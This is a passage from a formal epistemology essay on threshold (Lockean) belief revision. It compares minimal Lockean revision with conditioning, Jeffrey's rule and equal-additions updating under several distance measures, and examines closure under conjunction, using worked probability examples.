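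No threshold below 1 guarantees Weak Preservation for an agent who conditions. For a given λ, a counterexample assigns the four worlds in the table the probabilities 2λ − 1 + ε, 1 − λ − ε, 1 − λ − ε and ε, where ε is a small positive number. Then φ and ψ both have probability λ, and P(φ|ψ) is (2λ − 1 + ε)/λ, which is below λ whenever ε is below (1 − λ)². The table above uses λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01.

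A smaller ε brings P(φ|ψ) closer to (2λ − 1)/λ, the lower bound that Shear and Fitelson proved for conditioning on something one already believes. The same bound limits which beliefs minimal Lockean revision can keep. If she believes both φ and ψ after that revision, the bound applies to R, so R(φ|ψ) is at least (2λ − 1)/λ. By rigidity, R(φ|ψ) equals P(φ|ψ).

### Closed beliefs and the golden threshold

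Weak Preservation does hold for an agent whose beliefs are closed under conjunction. Shear and Fitelson thank Hans Rott for this observation. For such an agent, it also holds under any Jeffrey shift that raises the probability of ψ, because the new probability of φ lies between P(φ) and P(φ|ψ), both of which are at least λ.

An agent whose beliefs are not closed may also lose nothing when she conditions on ψ. She loses φ only if the probability of "φ and ψ" is below λ · P(ψ), which is a stricter condition than falling below λ. Suppose the same four worlds have probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06. Then φ and ψ each have probability 0.82, but their conjunction has probability 0.70, so she does not believe it. Since P(φ|ψ) is about 0.85, she keeps φ when she conditions on ψ and comes to believe the conjunction as well.

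A still weaker principle, Very Weak Preservation, requires only that an agent who believes φ and ψ does not come to believe not-φ when she revises by ψ. Conditioning can violate this principle at low thresholds. Let the threshold λ be 0.6, and let the probability be 0.21 for φ and ψ together, 0.39 for φ alone, 0.39 for ψ alone, and 0.01 for neither. Then φ and ψ each have probability 0.6, so she believes both. But P(φ|ψ) is 0.35, so after conditioning on ψ she believes not-φ, which now has probability 0.65.

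The lower bound on P(φ|ψ) rules out such a reversal when λ is above the positive solution of λ² + λ = 1, about 0.618, which Shear and Fitelson call the golden threshold.

The golden threshold also matters when she did not already believe ψ. If her beliefs are closed and λ is at most 0.618, she can lose a belief by conditioning on ψ only if she already believed not-ψ. Genin proves this by supposing that she loses φ. Then P(ψ) and P(φ|ψ) are both below λ, so the probability of "φ and ψ" is below λ². For λ at or below 0.618, λ² is at most 1 − λ, so "not both φ and ψ" has a probability above λ and she believes it. Since she also believes φ and her beliefs are closed, she believes not-ψ.

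The original bridge agent has closed beliefs and could lose φ only because her threshold was higher than this. Shear and Fitelson credit Jonathan Weisberg with first establishing this second result.

So which side of the golden threshold is better depends on whether an agent's beliefs are closed. An agent who accepts gaps in closure has a reason to set λ above 0.618, because otherwise learning one of her beliefs could reverse another. If her beliefs are closed, that can't happen, and setting λ at or below 0.618 also protects them against information that she did not previously reject. The drawback is that she would believe things she thinks have nearly a 40 per cent chance of being false, which is a rather undemanding standard for belief.

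In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) treat supposing something as a temporary revision and ask which of these principles it should obey. They find Very Weak Preservation "eminently reasonable", because it would be strange to believe both φ and ψ and yet reject φ on the supposition that ψ. They are unconvinced by Weak Preservation and see no obvious argument for it once belief does not require certainty.

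### The Review Paradox

Hannes Leitgeb offers an argument that puts pressure on exactly this point. *The Review Paradox* (2013), which he describes as a sequel to the preface paradox, concludes that rational belief is either closed under conjunction or has "a serious diachronic deficit", meaning that something goes wrong in how it changes over time. The deficit would come on top of the familiar oddity of believing two things but not their conjunction. Leitgeb gives four versions of the argument, and he returns to it in an appendix to *The Stability of Belief*. It can be stated with three premises:

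1. When the agent learns ψ, she conditions on it.
2. If two propositions are equally probable for her at a given time, she believes both or neither.
3. If she already believes ψ, learning ψ leaves her beliefs exactly as they were.

Suppose she believes φ and ψ, and then learns ψ. Since learning something she already believes changes nothing, she still believes φ. But she has conditioned on ψ, so ψ is now certain, and φ and "φ and ψ" have the same probability:

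P(φ and ψ|ψ) = P(φ|ψ).

She believes φ, and "φ and ψ" is just as probable, so she believes that too. Her beliefs have not changed, so she must have believed "φ and ψ" before she learned anything. The argument works for any two of her beliefs, so her beliefs are closed under conjunction.

A defender of threshold beliefs denies this conclusion, so she has to reject a premise. She cannot reject the premise about equal probabilities, because it follows from having a threshold. Others reject it. Lara Buchak, whose example Genin reports, imagines that a bus has hit your parked car. In one case, you know only that the blue company runs 90 per cent of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. Buchak thinks you may believe that a blue bus hit the car in the second case but not in the first, although the probability is 0.9 in both.

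Even if she is right, this hardly helps against Leitgeb's argument, which compares φ with "φ and ψ" when ψ is certain. Any evidence for φ then supports the conjunction equally well, so it would be odd to believe one and not the other.

The remaining premise is that learning an old belief changes nothing. Shear and Fitelson would reject it for the same reason that they excuse the lottery agent, which is that becoming certain of something one merely believed means learning something new. In the example where φ and ψ both start at 0.8, the agent gave a probability of 0.2 to no delivery having been missed, and in that case φ had a probability of 0.95. When she rules that case out, she loses some of her best reasons for expecting the bridge to open on time, and it is hard to see why her other beliefs should have to stay the same. The premise sounds obvious mainly because "she already believed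 it" suggests that she had nothing left to learn, which would be true if belief were certainty.

The argument does show that a threshold agent who believes φ and ψ but not their conjunction must gain or lose a belief when she conditions on ψ. Conditioning makes φ and "φ and ψ" equally probable, so she gains the conjunction if both reach the threshold and loses φ if neither does. She lost φ when the conjunction was at 0.61 and gained the conjunction when it was at 0.70.

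*Belief Revision from Probability* treats gaining and losing beliefs as separate matters. Its own theory of belief, which is not a simple threshold theory, guarantees that you never lose a belief by discovering something you already believe, though you may form new ones. The paper points out that threshold theories guarantee neither that you will keep your old beliefs nor that you will form no new ones. They guarantee only that you will not reverse a belief, and only if the threshold is above about 0.62. So a threshold agent who conditions on something she already believes cannot count on keeping her other beliefs unless her beliefs are closed.

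Minimal Lockean revision gives the threshold agent another way to avoid Leitgeb's conclusion. It satisfies the premise that learning an old belief changes nothing, since R equals P whenever she already believes ψ. Because she uses a threshold, it also satisfies the premise about equal probabilities. But she does not condition on ψ, so φ and ψ each stay at 0.8 and "φ and ψ" stays at 0.61. φ and the conjunction therefore never become equally probable, and she still believes φ and ψ separately but not their conjunction, with no beliefs gained or lost. Leitgeb's conclusion thus depends on the assumption that learning makes the agent certain.

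This answer depends on the agent having a good reason not to condition. If she opens the delivery log and sees the gap for herself, minimal Lockean revision still leaves ψ at 0.8. But she is now almost certain of ψ, and given her old conditional probabilities, φ should be at about 0.76, which is below her threshold for belief.

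## In what sense is this the smallest change?

Whether R is the smallest change depends on how one measures the distance between probability functions. An agent who stops at the threshold moves only part of the way towards the conditioned state, but infinitely many other probability functions also give ψ a probability of λ, and some might be closer to her prior than R is.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

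Flaminio and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. If P is the prior and Q a possible new probability function, the divergence of Q from P is

D(Q, P) = the sum over all worlds w of Q(w) · ln(Q(w)/P(w)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a world with Q(w) = 0 contributes nothing. The ratio Q(w)/P(w) is the factor by which the probability of w has changed. The divergence is therefore the average logarithm of these factors, weighted by the new probabilities.

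Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, notes that D(Q, P) is never negative and is zero only if Q and P are the same function. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because D(Q, P) usually differs from D(P, Q).

The first two properties follow from the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Taking x = P(w)/Q(w) and summing over the worlds where Q(w) is positive gives

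−D(Q, P) = sum of Q(w) · ln(P(w)/Q(w)) ≤ sum of (P(w) − Q(w)) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the Q(w) add up to 1 over these worlds and the P(w) add up to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if P(w) = Q(w) for every world w.

### Why R has the least divergence

Suppose the agent must end up believing ψ, so that Q(ψ) is at least λ, and nothing else constrains her. Write α for Q(ψ). In a world where ψ is true, Q(w) = α · Q(w|ψ) and P(w) = P(ψ) · P(w|ψ), so

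ln(Q(w)/P(w)) = ln(α/P(ψ)) + ln(Q(w|ψ)/P(w|ψ)).

The same holds for the other worlds, with not-ψ in place of ψ and 1 − α in place of α. Summing over all worlds splits the divergence into three parts:

D(Q, P) = [α · ln(α/P(ψ)) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/P(not-ψ))] + α · D₁ + (1 − α) · D₂.

The part in square brackets depends only on how much the probability of ψ has changed. D₁ is the divergence between the new and old probabilities given ψ, and D₂ is the divergence between the new and old probabilities given not-ψ.

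For any α, the agent can make D₁ and D₂ zero by keeping her old conditional probabilities, and if α is below 1, this is the only way to do it. Keeping these probabilities fixed is rigidity, so the best function for any given α is the one that Jeffrey's rule produces.

It remains to choose α. The slope of the part in brackets is

ln(α/P(ψ)) − ln((1 − α)/P(not-ψ)),

which is zero at α = P(ψ) and positive above it. If P(ψ) is below λ, every permitted α lies on the rising side, and the smallest one, λ, is best. The result is R. If P(ψ) is already at least λ, the agent can leave α at P(ψ), and the divergence is then zero because nothing has changed. The result is again R, which equals P in this case. A single constraint, that ψ should have a probability of at least λ, therefore gives both branches of minimal Lockean revision.

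Flaminio and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to prove a slightly weaker result. They compare R only with functions that give ψ a probability of exactly λ, and rely on the maximum and minimum in their definition to cover propositions that the agent already believes. The maximum and minimum are unnecessary if the requirement is instead a probability of at least λ, which is also the Lockean thesis's condition for believing ψ.

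Conditioning minimises the same quantity. If ψ must reach 1, the part in brackets is −ln P(ψ) whatever else the agent does, and the third part vanishes. Only D₁ is left, and she makes it zero by keeping her old probabilities given ψ, which is to say by conditioning. In the bridge example, the two minima are

R: 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

conditioning: ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

So R is a smaller change than conditioning only because it has to satisfy a weaker constraint, and the principle of minimal change cannot determine which constraint the new information imposes.

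### Reversing the order

Although the divergence is not symmetric, Jeffrey's rule also minimises it with P and Q exchanged, giving the smallest D(P, Q) among the functions Q that give ψ the required probability. Jacobs reports this older result, citing a textbook by Joseph Halpern. The proof is the same as before, except that the weights on the parts are the old probabilities of ψ and not-ψ instead of the new ones. For the bridge agent the minimum is about 0.223.

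With the order reversed, conditioning is infinitely far from the prior, because it gives probability 0 to worlds that have positive probability under P. Every other function that makes ψ certain is also infinitely far from the prior, so D(P, Q) cannot single out conditioning as the best way to become certain, as D(Q, P) can.

This theorem is easy to confuse with Jacobs's own main result about Jeffrey's rule, which concerns an agent who predicts observations from a hidden cause. Jacobs's result is that updating by Jeffrey's rule never increases the divergence between her predictions and what she observes. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a shorter proof. The result is about fitting the evidence, and it does not select R, because when the evidence is simply a new probability for ψ, every function with that probability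 for ψ fits it perfectly.

### Adding up the differences

A simpler measure is the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities. Flaminio and colleagues show that R is also closer to P than the conditioned distribution is by this measure, whenever P(ψ) is below λ. Under R, the ψ-worlds together gain λ − P(ψ) and the other worlds lose the same amount, so the total change is 2(λ − P(ψ)). Under conditioning, the total is 2(1 − P(ψ)). For the bridge agent, the total is 0.6 under R and 1.0 under conditioning.

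But this measure is "too rough", as they admit, to distinguish R from other ways of raising ψ to λ. Any function that raises ψ to λ by only adding probability to ψ-worlds and only taking it from the others has the same total, however it distributes the gains and losses. For example, the bridge agent could take 0.3 from the world where no delivery was missed and the bridge opens on time. If she adds it to the world where a delivery was missed and the bridge opens on time, her probability for φ stays at 0.87. If she adds it to the world where a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late, her probability for φ falls to 0.57. Both changes have a total of 0.6, the same as R.

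Other measures do single R out. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, showed that Jeffrey's rule gives the closest permissible function on several plausible measures, including the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Not every reasonable measure gives the same answer, however. Naudts (2019), in *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence*, found that minimising the Hellinger distance and minimising a quadratic divergence lead to different updates.

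### Squared distance and a different rule

The quadratic measure is based on ordinary geometric distance. It treats a probability function as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the worlds, and adds up the squares of the changes. The nearest function that gives ψ a probability of λ raises the probabilities of all ψ-worlds by equal amounts and lowers those of all other worlds by equal amounts. If this would make some world's probability negative, that probability becomes 0 and the rest of the reduction comes from the remaining non-ψ-worlds.

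The bridge agent has to add a total of 0.3 to the two ψ-worlds, so each gains 0.15. She also has to take 0.3 from the other two worlds, but "neither" starts at only 0.02, so it falls to 0 and "φ and not-ψ" loses the remaining 0.28.

| World | Prior | R | Least squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 0.39 | 0.624 | 0.54 |
| ψ and not-φ | 0.11 | 0.176 | 0.26 |
| φ and not-ψ | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
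| neither | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0 |

Her probability for φ is now 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, so she stops believing that the bridge opens on time. She also drops "φ or not-ψ", and ends with exactly the beliefs that conditioning would have given her. Yet by its own measure this is a smaller change than R:

| Measure | R | Least squared distance | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
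| Sum of squared changes | 0.142 | 0.124 | 0.395 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.693 |

Conditioning is the largest of the three changes by all three measures, but whether R is the smallest depends on the measure. In this case, whether the agent keeps her belief depends on which of the last two measures is used.

### The case for equal additions

Leitgeb, who proposed the Review Paradox, and Richard Pettigrew defend this rule in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), starting from the idea that an agent should try to be as accurate as possible. They measure the inaccuracy of a probability function Q at a world by the squared distance between Q and the ideal function for that world, which gives that world probability 1 and every other world 0. In a companion paper, they argue that only quadratic measures like this one keep an agent who pursues accuracy out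 of certain dilemmas.

When evidence requires a new probability for ψ, the agent looks for the function that meets the requirement and has the lowest expected inaccuracy, judged by her prior. The expected inaccuracy of Q is

1 − 2 · (sum of P(w) · Q(w)) + (sum of Q(w)²),

which equals the squared distance between Q and P plus an amount that depends only on P. Minimising one therefore minimises the other. For the bridge agent, the expected inaccuracy is about 0.747 under R and 0.729 under equal additions. Leitgeb and Pettigrew conclude that Jeffrey's rule sometimes makes an agent less accurate than she could expect to be.

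They accept that their rule can, unusually, lower a world's probability to 0 without ruling that world out, since it can also raise a probability from 0, which Jeffrey's rule cannot do. They count this as an advantage because an agent can then come to believe something she once gave no credence.

Their rule also does not converge to conditioning as the new probability of ψ approaches 1. They think it shouldn't, because learning ψ for certain removes worlds from consideration, so the agent no longer cares how accurate she would be in them. Giving ψ a high probability, even 1, only restricts which functions she may adopt, and she still averages her inaccuracy over all the worlds.

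### Levinstein's objection

Ben Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, replies with an example about a car behind a door. You are almost sure that the car is blue, and your probability that it is red is about 0.05. Your probability that ghosts exist is 0.0005, and you think this is unrelated to the car's colour. When the door opens, the light is fairly good, and your probability that the car is red rises to 0.99.

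Under Jeffrey's rule, your probability for ghosts stays at 0.0005. Under equal additions it rises to about 0.47, because the two worlds with a red car, one with ghosts and one without, each gain about 0.47. The world with ghosts started with a probability of only 0.000025. If you had become certain that the car was red and conditioned, your probability for ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005, and a small doubt about the car's colour should not raise it so much.

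In a second example, the agent thinks the president has a 43 per cent chance of re-election, but only a 25 per cent chance if unemployment rises. She then becomes 98 per cent sure that unemployment will rise. With equal additions, her probability for re-election rises slightly, to 44 per cent, although she thought rising unemployment would make re-election less likely.

The bridge example shows a milder version of the same effect. The agent's probability for an on-time opening given a missed delivery was 0.78, and equal additions lower it to 0.54/0.80 = 0.675. She has learned only that a delivery was probably missed, which gives her no reason to believe that missed deliveries cause more delay than she thought.

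The outcome also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose she splits the world where a delivery was missed and the bridge opens late into two equally probable worlds, according to whether the mayor is in town that day. Each of the three ψ-worlds now gains 0.1 instead of 0.15, and her probability for φ becomes 0.49 + 0.20 = 0.69, compared with 0.74 before the split. Under R it is 0.816 in both cases, because R multiplies the probabilities of all the ψ-worlds by the same factor, and splitting a world does not change their total.

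Leitgeb and Pettigrew can still recover Jeffrey's rule. They treat the constraints on the new function as supplied by the agent. If she adds rigidity to them, only the function given by Jeffrey's rule is left, so it is trivially the most accurate one available. They see the two rules as answers to the same problem under different constraints, and they doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires rigidity.

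Levinstein finds this move ad hoc. If accuracy is the agent's basic aim, she should not give up expected accuracy to preserve some relation among her old probabilities. On a good measure of accuracy, pursuing expected accuracy should preserve that relation anyway. He therefore rejects the squared measure and points to the logarithmic score, on which the inaccuracy of Q at a world w is −ln Q(w). He proves that minimising this score leads to Jeffrey's rule. The expected logarithmic score of Q, judged by P, is D(P, Q) plus an amount that depends only on P, so for a fixed P the same Q minimises both the expected score and the divergence.

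One could try to use the squared measure to assess an agent's present beliefs but not to update them. Levinstein imagines Alice, who does this and updates by Jeffrey's rule. Before the door opens, she expects someone who gives ghosts 0.47 and a red car 0.99 to be more accurate than someone who gives them 0.0005 and 0.99. But if she then saw the red car, she would adopt the second person's probabilities. Levinstein thinks this is at least uncomfortable, because the way she ranks other people's accuracy conflicts with the way she responds to evidence.

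His examples are strong evidence against equal additions as a general rule, but weaker evidence for the logarithmic score. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson argue that the history of science contains many counterexamples to the standard scoring rules. If they are right, a score can lead to a sensible updating rule without capturing what makes beliefs good. The case for R as the smallest change then depends less on any one measure than on the judgement that an agent should keep her conditional probabilities given ψ and given not-ψ. Divergence is a suitable measure for someone who already makes that judgement.

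### Fewer changes to what she believes

All these measures compare probabilities, but Flaminio and colleagues describe minimal revision as making "the fewest possible changes to the existing belief set". The size of a change in probabilities doesn't determine how many beliefs change. A tiny shift can remove a belief whose probability was just above the threshold, and a large shift far from the threshold may change no beliefs.

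They use the following example for a different purpose, to show that their rule can violate AGM's Preservation postulate. There are four worlds, with probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, and the threshold is 7/8. ψ is true in worlds 1 and 2, and φ is true in worlds 2, 3 and 4. For instance, ψ could mean "a delivery was missed" and φ "the bridge opens on time", so that the bridge opens late only in world 1. The agent gives φ a probability of exactly 7/8, and she believes only φ and the logical truth.

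She now revises by ψ, which has a probability of 3/8. R multiplies the probabilities of worlds 1 and 2 by 7/3 and those of worlds 3 and 4 by 1/5. World 1 rises from 1/8 to 7/24, so R(φ) = 17/24, or about 0.71, and she gives φ up. But she could have accepted ψ without losing φ:

| World | Prior | R | Another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ψ and not-φ | 1/8 | 7/24 | 1/8 |
| 2: φ and ψ | 1/4 | 7/12 | 3/4 |
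| 3: φ and not-ψ | 1/4 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 4: φ and not-ψ | 3/8 | 3/40 | 1/16 |
| Probability of ψ | 3/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Probability of φ | 7/8 | 17/24 | 7/8 |

With either new function, she adds three beliefs: ψ, "ψ or world 3" and "ψ or world 4". The last two follow from ψ, so any agent who accepts ψ must add all three. The only difference is that R also removes φ, so the function in the last column makes fewer changes to her beliefs, and no function on which she accepts ψ could make fewer.

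It is the larger change when measured by divergence, at about 0.63 against 0.54 for R, but the two are tied at 1 when measured by the sum of absolute changes. So R minimises divergence here but does not make the fewest possible changes to the belief set, and the description by Flaminio and colleagues is false if taken literally.

It is not always clear which of two revisions of a belief set is the smaller change. In *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, Schulte (2002) treats adding beliefs and withdrawing them as separate kinds of change. One revision withdraws more than another only if it withdraws everything the other does and something else, and additions are compared in the same way. In his example, an agent believes that two objects are both on a table and learns that they are not both there. She can keep her belief about the first object and conclude that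 the second is missing, which adds a belief about the second. Or she can suspend judgement about each of them, which withdraws her belief about the first. Neither revision is smaller in both respects.

Schulte considers only sets of beliefs closed under logical consequence, and this restriction matters when λ = 7/8. Under the function in the last column, the agent believes φ and ψ but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 3/4. If her beliefs had to be closed, keeping φ would mean adding the conjunction and everything that follows from it. She would then keep one belief but gain several new ones, and the revision by R, which leaves her with ψ and its consequences, would be one of the two revisions that no other improves on. The counterexample to "fewest possible changes" thus depends on allowing belief sets that are not closed. Flaminio and colleagues allow such sets, so they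 cannot exclude the function in the last column on this ground.

They could exclude this function because it breaks rigidity by raising the agent's probability for φ given ψ from 2/3 to 6/7. But she needs some such rise to keep believing φ once she believes ψ. When the threshold is 7/8, an agent who believes both must give φ a probability of at least 6/7 given ψ, and no Jeffrey shift can raise hers from 2/3 to that level.

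R does make the fewest changes to the agent's beliefs among the Jeffrey shifts that bring ψ up to the threshold or beyond, because she would also gain or lose the same beliefs, and perhaps others, if she went further than λ. So R changes both her beliefs and her probabilities as little as possible, provided that she keeps her conditional probabilities fixed.

It is hard to see why she should give up this proviso to save φ. She thought the bridge had a two in three chance of opening on time if a delivery was missed. On hearing that a delivery was missed, she would have to decide that such delays are much less serious than she had thought, only because she would otherwise lose a belief. In a person, this would look like wishful thinking. Keeping as many beliefs as possible therefore makes sense as an aim only when choosing among changes that respect the agent's evidence.

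### Leaving alone what the information does not address

If rigidity does most of the work, it would be better to argue for it directly than to choose a measure of distance that produces it. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules*, attempt this. They complain that theorists have used different notions of distance to justify different rules, and that the merits of each notion are controversial. In their framework, new information is a constraint on the agent's new probability function, and they represent it by the set of all functions that satisfy it. They then propose two axioms:

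1. Responsiveness: the agent's new probability function satisfies the constraint.
2. Conservativeness: if the information is silent on the probability of one proposition given another, that conditional probability does not change.

The answer depends on what it means for information to be silent on a probability. One natural definition, that information is silent on any probability it allows to take any value, is too broad. Suppose the bridge agent learns that ψ has a probability of 0.8. This allows φ to have any probability from 0 to 1, so φ should stay at 0.87. It also allows φ to have any probability given ψ or given not-ψ, so these should stay at 0.78 and 0.96. But those two values give φ a probability of 0.816, as under R, not 0.87. Dietrich and colleagues prove that with three or more worlds, no rule that covers all such cases can satisfy both axioms under this definition.

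They therefore define silence more strictly. Information is silent on the probability of A given B, where B includes A, only if that probability can still take any value after the rest of the agent's probabilities are fixed. The rest are the probability of B and the probabilities given A, given the remainder of B, and given not-B. In the bridge example, the agent can shift any amount of probability between the two ψ-worlds without changing the total for ψ, so the information is silent on the probability of φ given ψ. It is likewise silent on the probability of φ given not-ψ, but not on the unconditional probability of φ. If she held fixed the probabilities of a missed delivery given an on-time opening and given a late one, changing the probability of φ would usually change that of ψ as well.

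This stricter definition removes the conflict. When the information is a new probability for ψ, conservativeness preserves the probabilities given ψ and given not-ψ, and responsiveness supplies the new probability of ψ, so the agent must follow Jeffrey's rule. When the information is that ψ is certain, the same two axioms lead to conditioning. Dietrich and colleagues also prove the converse, that both rules satisfy the axioms, which is harder because it requires finding every conditional probability on which the information is silent.

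The axioms apply to other kinds of information too. For instance, an agent may learn that the probability of rain given a rainy forecast is 9/10, but learn nothing about how likely a rainy forecast is. The axioms then require her to change the conditional probability to 9/10 and keep her old probability for the forecast.

Equal additions violate conservativeness, since they change the probability of φ given ψ from 0.78 to 0.675 when the information concerns only ψ. The function that preserved belief in φ in the λ = 7/8 case also violates it. But this objection will not persuade someone who doubts that rationality requires rigidity. Dietrich and colleagues describe conservativeness as a more general version of earlier rigidity conditions, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew could reject it for the same reasons.

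The axioms do clarify what the dispute is about. If a report of a missed delivery also gives the agent reason to think that delays are getting worse, her information bears on the probability of φ given ψ, so conservativeness does not require her to keep that probability fixed.

The two axioms don't settle the new probability of ψ, which is where minimal Lockean revision differs from other Jeffrey shifts. Its constraint is that ψ should have a probability of at least λ. Dietrich and colleagues mention a constraint of this form, that a proposition has a probability of at least 9/10, as an example of information that neither Bayes's nor Jeffrey's rule covers. Such information doesn't constrain the probabilities given ψ or given not-ψ, so the axioms still require rigidity. But they allow any new probability for ψ from λ up to 1. The bridge agent would satisfy both axioms if she stopped at 0.8,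 went on to 0.9 or became certain. Only a further appeal to minimal change requires her to stop at 0.8.

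## Can the revised beliefs be closed under logic, and which postulates hold?

When the bridge agent stops at 0.8, she believes that the bridge opens on time and that a delivery was missed, but not that both are true, so her beliefs are not closed under conjunction. Whether this should concern her depends partly on how often threshold beliefs are closed under logic at all.

### When threshold beliefs are closed

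With finitely many worlds, an agent whose beliefs are closed also believes the conjunction of all of them. Call this strongest belief S. Flaminio and colleagues prove that a Lockean belief set is closed exactly when it contains a proposition S that meets two conditions:

1. The agent believes nothing less probable than S.
2. Each world where S is true is more probable than all the worlds outside S taken together.

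The conditions are sufficient for the following reason. Any proposition that does not follow from S is false in at least one S-world, and that world is more probable than all the worlds outside S together. The proposition is therefore less probable than S, even if it is true in every world outside S, so Condition 1 rules out her believing it. All her beliefs therefore follow from S. She also believes everything that follows from S, because it is at least as probable as S.

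Conversely, suppose her beliefs are closed and S is the strongest of them. Condition 1 holds because S entails all the others. If condition 2 failed, some S-world w would be no more probable than not-S. The proposition that w is not the actual world would then have a probability of at least P(S), so she would believe it. But S does not entail it, so S would not be her strongest belief, contrary to assumption.

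Flaminio and colleagues illustrate this with four worlds of probability 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. If we call them A, B, C and D, the agent's beliefs depend on her threshold as follows:

| Threshold λ | Strongest belief | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5, up to 0.6 | A | yes |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | none | no |
| above 0.7, up to 0.9 | A or B | yes |
| above 0.9, up to 0.95 | none | no |
| above 0.95 | the logical truth | yes |

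At λ = 0.6 she believes or disbelieves every proposition, since each is either true or false in world A. At λ = 0.9 she believes only what holds in both A and B. At λ = 0.7 she believes "A or B" (0.9) and "A, C or D" (0.7) but not their conjunction, A. At this threshold "A or B" fails condition 1, though it still meets condition 2 because A and B are each more probable than C and D together.

Flaminio and colleagues say that a probability function has a step at a world if some worlds are less probable than it and their total probability is lower than its own. Here A and B are steps, because 0.6 exceeds 0.4 and 0.3 exceeds 0.1. Each step gives a closed belief set, whose strongest belief consists of the step world and every world at least as probable. Without a step, the beliefs are closed only if λ is so high that the agent believes nothing but logical truths. In the five-ticket lottery all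 worlds are equally probable, so there are no steps.

The bridge agent's probabilities, 0.48, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.02, have steps at 0.39 and 0.11. The step at 0.39 gives φ, her strongest belief. The step at 0.11 gives "φ or ψ", which would be her strongest belief at a threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.88, she would believe "φ or ψ" and "φ or not-ψ" but not φ, even though those two beliefs together entail φ.

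Closure also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Flaminio and colleagues show that a strongest belief consisting of n worlds must have a probability above n/(n + 1), so one with ten worlds needs more than 0.909. Suppose the bridge agent, whose threshold is 0.8, starts to consider a fair coin toss unrelated to the bridge. This splits each of her four worlds in two. The world where φ and ψ are true and the coin lands heads has probability 0.195, so she believes, at 0.805, that it is not the actual world. She also believes φ, at 0.87. The conjunction of these two beliefs has a probability of only 0.675, so she does not believe it, and her beliefs are no longer closed under logic.

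### The missing conjunction

Minimal Lockean revision creates gaps of its own. Suppose the agent did not believe ψ and now revises by it. R multiplies the probability of every ψ-world by λ/P(ψ), so

R(φ and ψ) = P(φ and ψ) · λ/P(ψ) = λ · P(φ|ψ).

If φ is false in some ψ-world, P(φ|ψ) is below 1, so the product λ · P(φ|ψ) is below λ. She therefore believes "φ and ψ" only if ψ entails φ, in which case the conjunction is equivalent to ψ. In the bridge example, the product is 0.8 · 0.78 = 0.624.

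This applies to every belief that does not follow from ψ, including those that the news gives her no reason to doubt. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the bridge has four lanes, and the number of lanes is independent of the deliveries. After the revision she still believes with probability 0.99 that the bridge has four lanes, and she believes with probability 0.8 that a delivery was missed. The conjunction has probability 0.792, so she does not believe it.

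A slightly larger shift would fix this case. If she moved ψ to α instead of λ, the conjunction would have probability α · P(φ|ψ). An α of about 0.81 is enough for the four lanes, but no α is enough for the on-time opening, where the conjunction would reach only P(φ|ψ) = 0.78 even if she were certain of ψ. In general, if conditioning on ψ would remove a belief, no Jeffrey shift lets the agent believe its conjunction with ψ. These are the same beliefs that she might prefer to stop at the threshold to keep.

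The result also limits what she can learn by induction. Let ψ be "the first fifty ravens are black" and let H be "all ravens are black". H entails ψ, so "H and ψ" is the same proposition as H, and R(H) = λ · P(H|ψ), which is below λ. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for H and 0.01 for the first fifty ravens being black and some later one not being black. Conditioning on ψ raises H to 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. Minimal Lockean revision with λ at 0.8 raises it only to 0.76, so she does not believe it. However strongly ψ supports H, a single minimal revision by ψ cannot make her believe H, or any other hypothesis that entails ψ and goes beyond it. Raising ψ to 0.85 would have been enough for her to believe H in this example. This seems to me a more serious problem than the gap in the bridge example, since scientists often accept a hypothesis because they have observed something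 it entails.

### When the revised beliefs are closed

The closure condition, applied to R, shows exactly when the revised beliefs are closed under logic. Suppose again that the agent did not believe ψ. After the revision, ψ has probability λ, the lowest probability a belief can have. If her new beliefs are closed, their strongest member S entails ψ and is at least as probable as ψ. Since every world has positive probability, S must be ψ. She then believes only ψ and its consequences.

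Condition 1 holds automatically for ψ, because no belief can be less probable than λ. Condition 2 requires every ψ-world w to have R(w) above 1 − λ. Since R(w) = P(w) · λ/P(ψ), this means that

P(w) > ((1 − λ)/λ) · P(ψ) for every world w where ψ is true.

This is Flaminio and colleagues' theorem on closed revisions. The theorem is correct, but their printed proof that the inequality is necessary compares 1 − λ with the old probabilities of the ψ-worlds when it should use the new ones.

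For λ = 0.8, closure requires every ψ-world to have more than a quarter of ψ's prior probability. The bridge agent's ψ-worlds have probabilities 0.39 and 0.11. The smaller is just under 0.125, a quarter of their total, so her revised beliefs are not closed. The second agent's four worlds have probabilities 0.30, 0.53, 0.15 and 0.02. Her ψ-worlds are those with 0.30 and 0.15, and both exceed a quarter of their total, 0.45. Her revised beliefs are therefore closed, but unlike the bridge agent, she no longer believes φ.

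Few revisions can meet the condition. At λ = 0.8, ψ can be true in at most three worlds, since four worlds cannot each have more than a quarter of the total. At λ = 0.9, the limit is eight. At any threshold up to 2/3, the limit is one, so the information would have to settle every question the agent is considering. An agent with ordinary background beliefs, such as the one about the four lanes, will almost always keep some of them and so lose closure.

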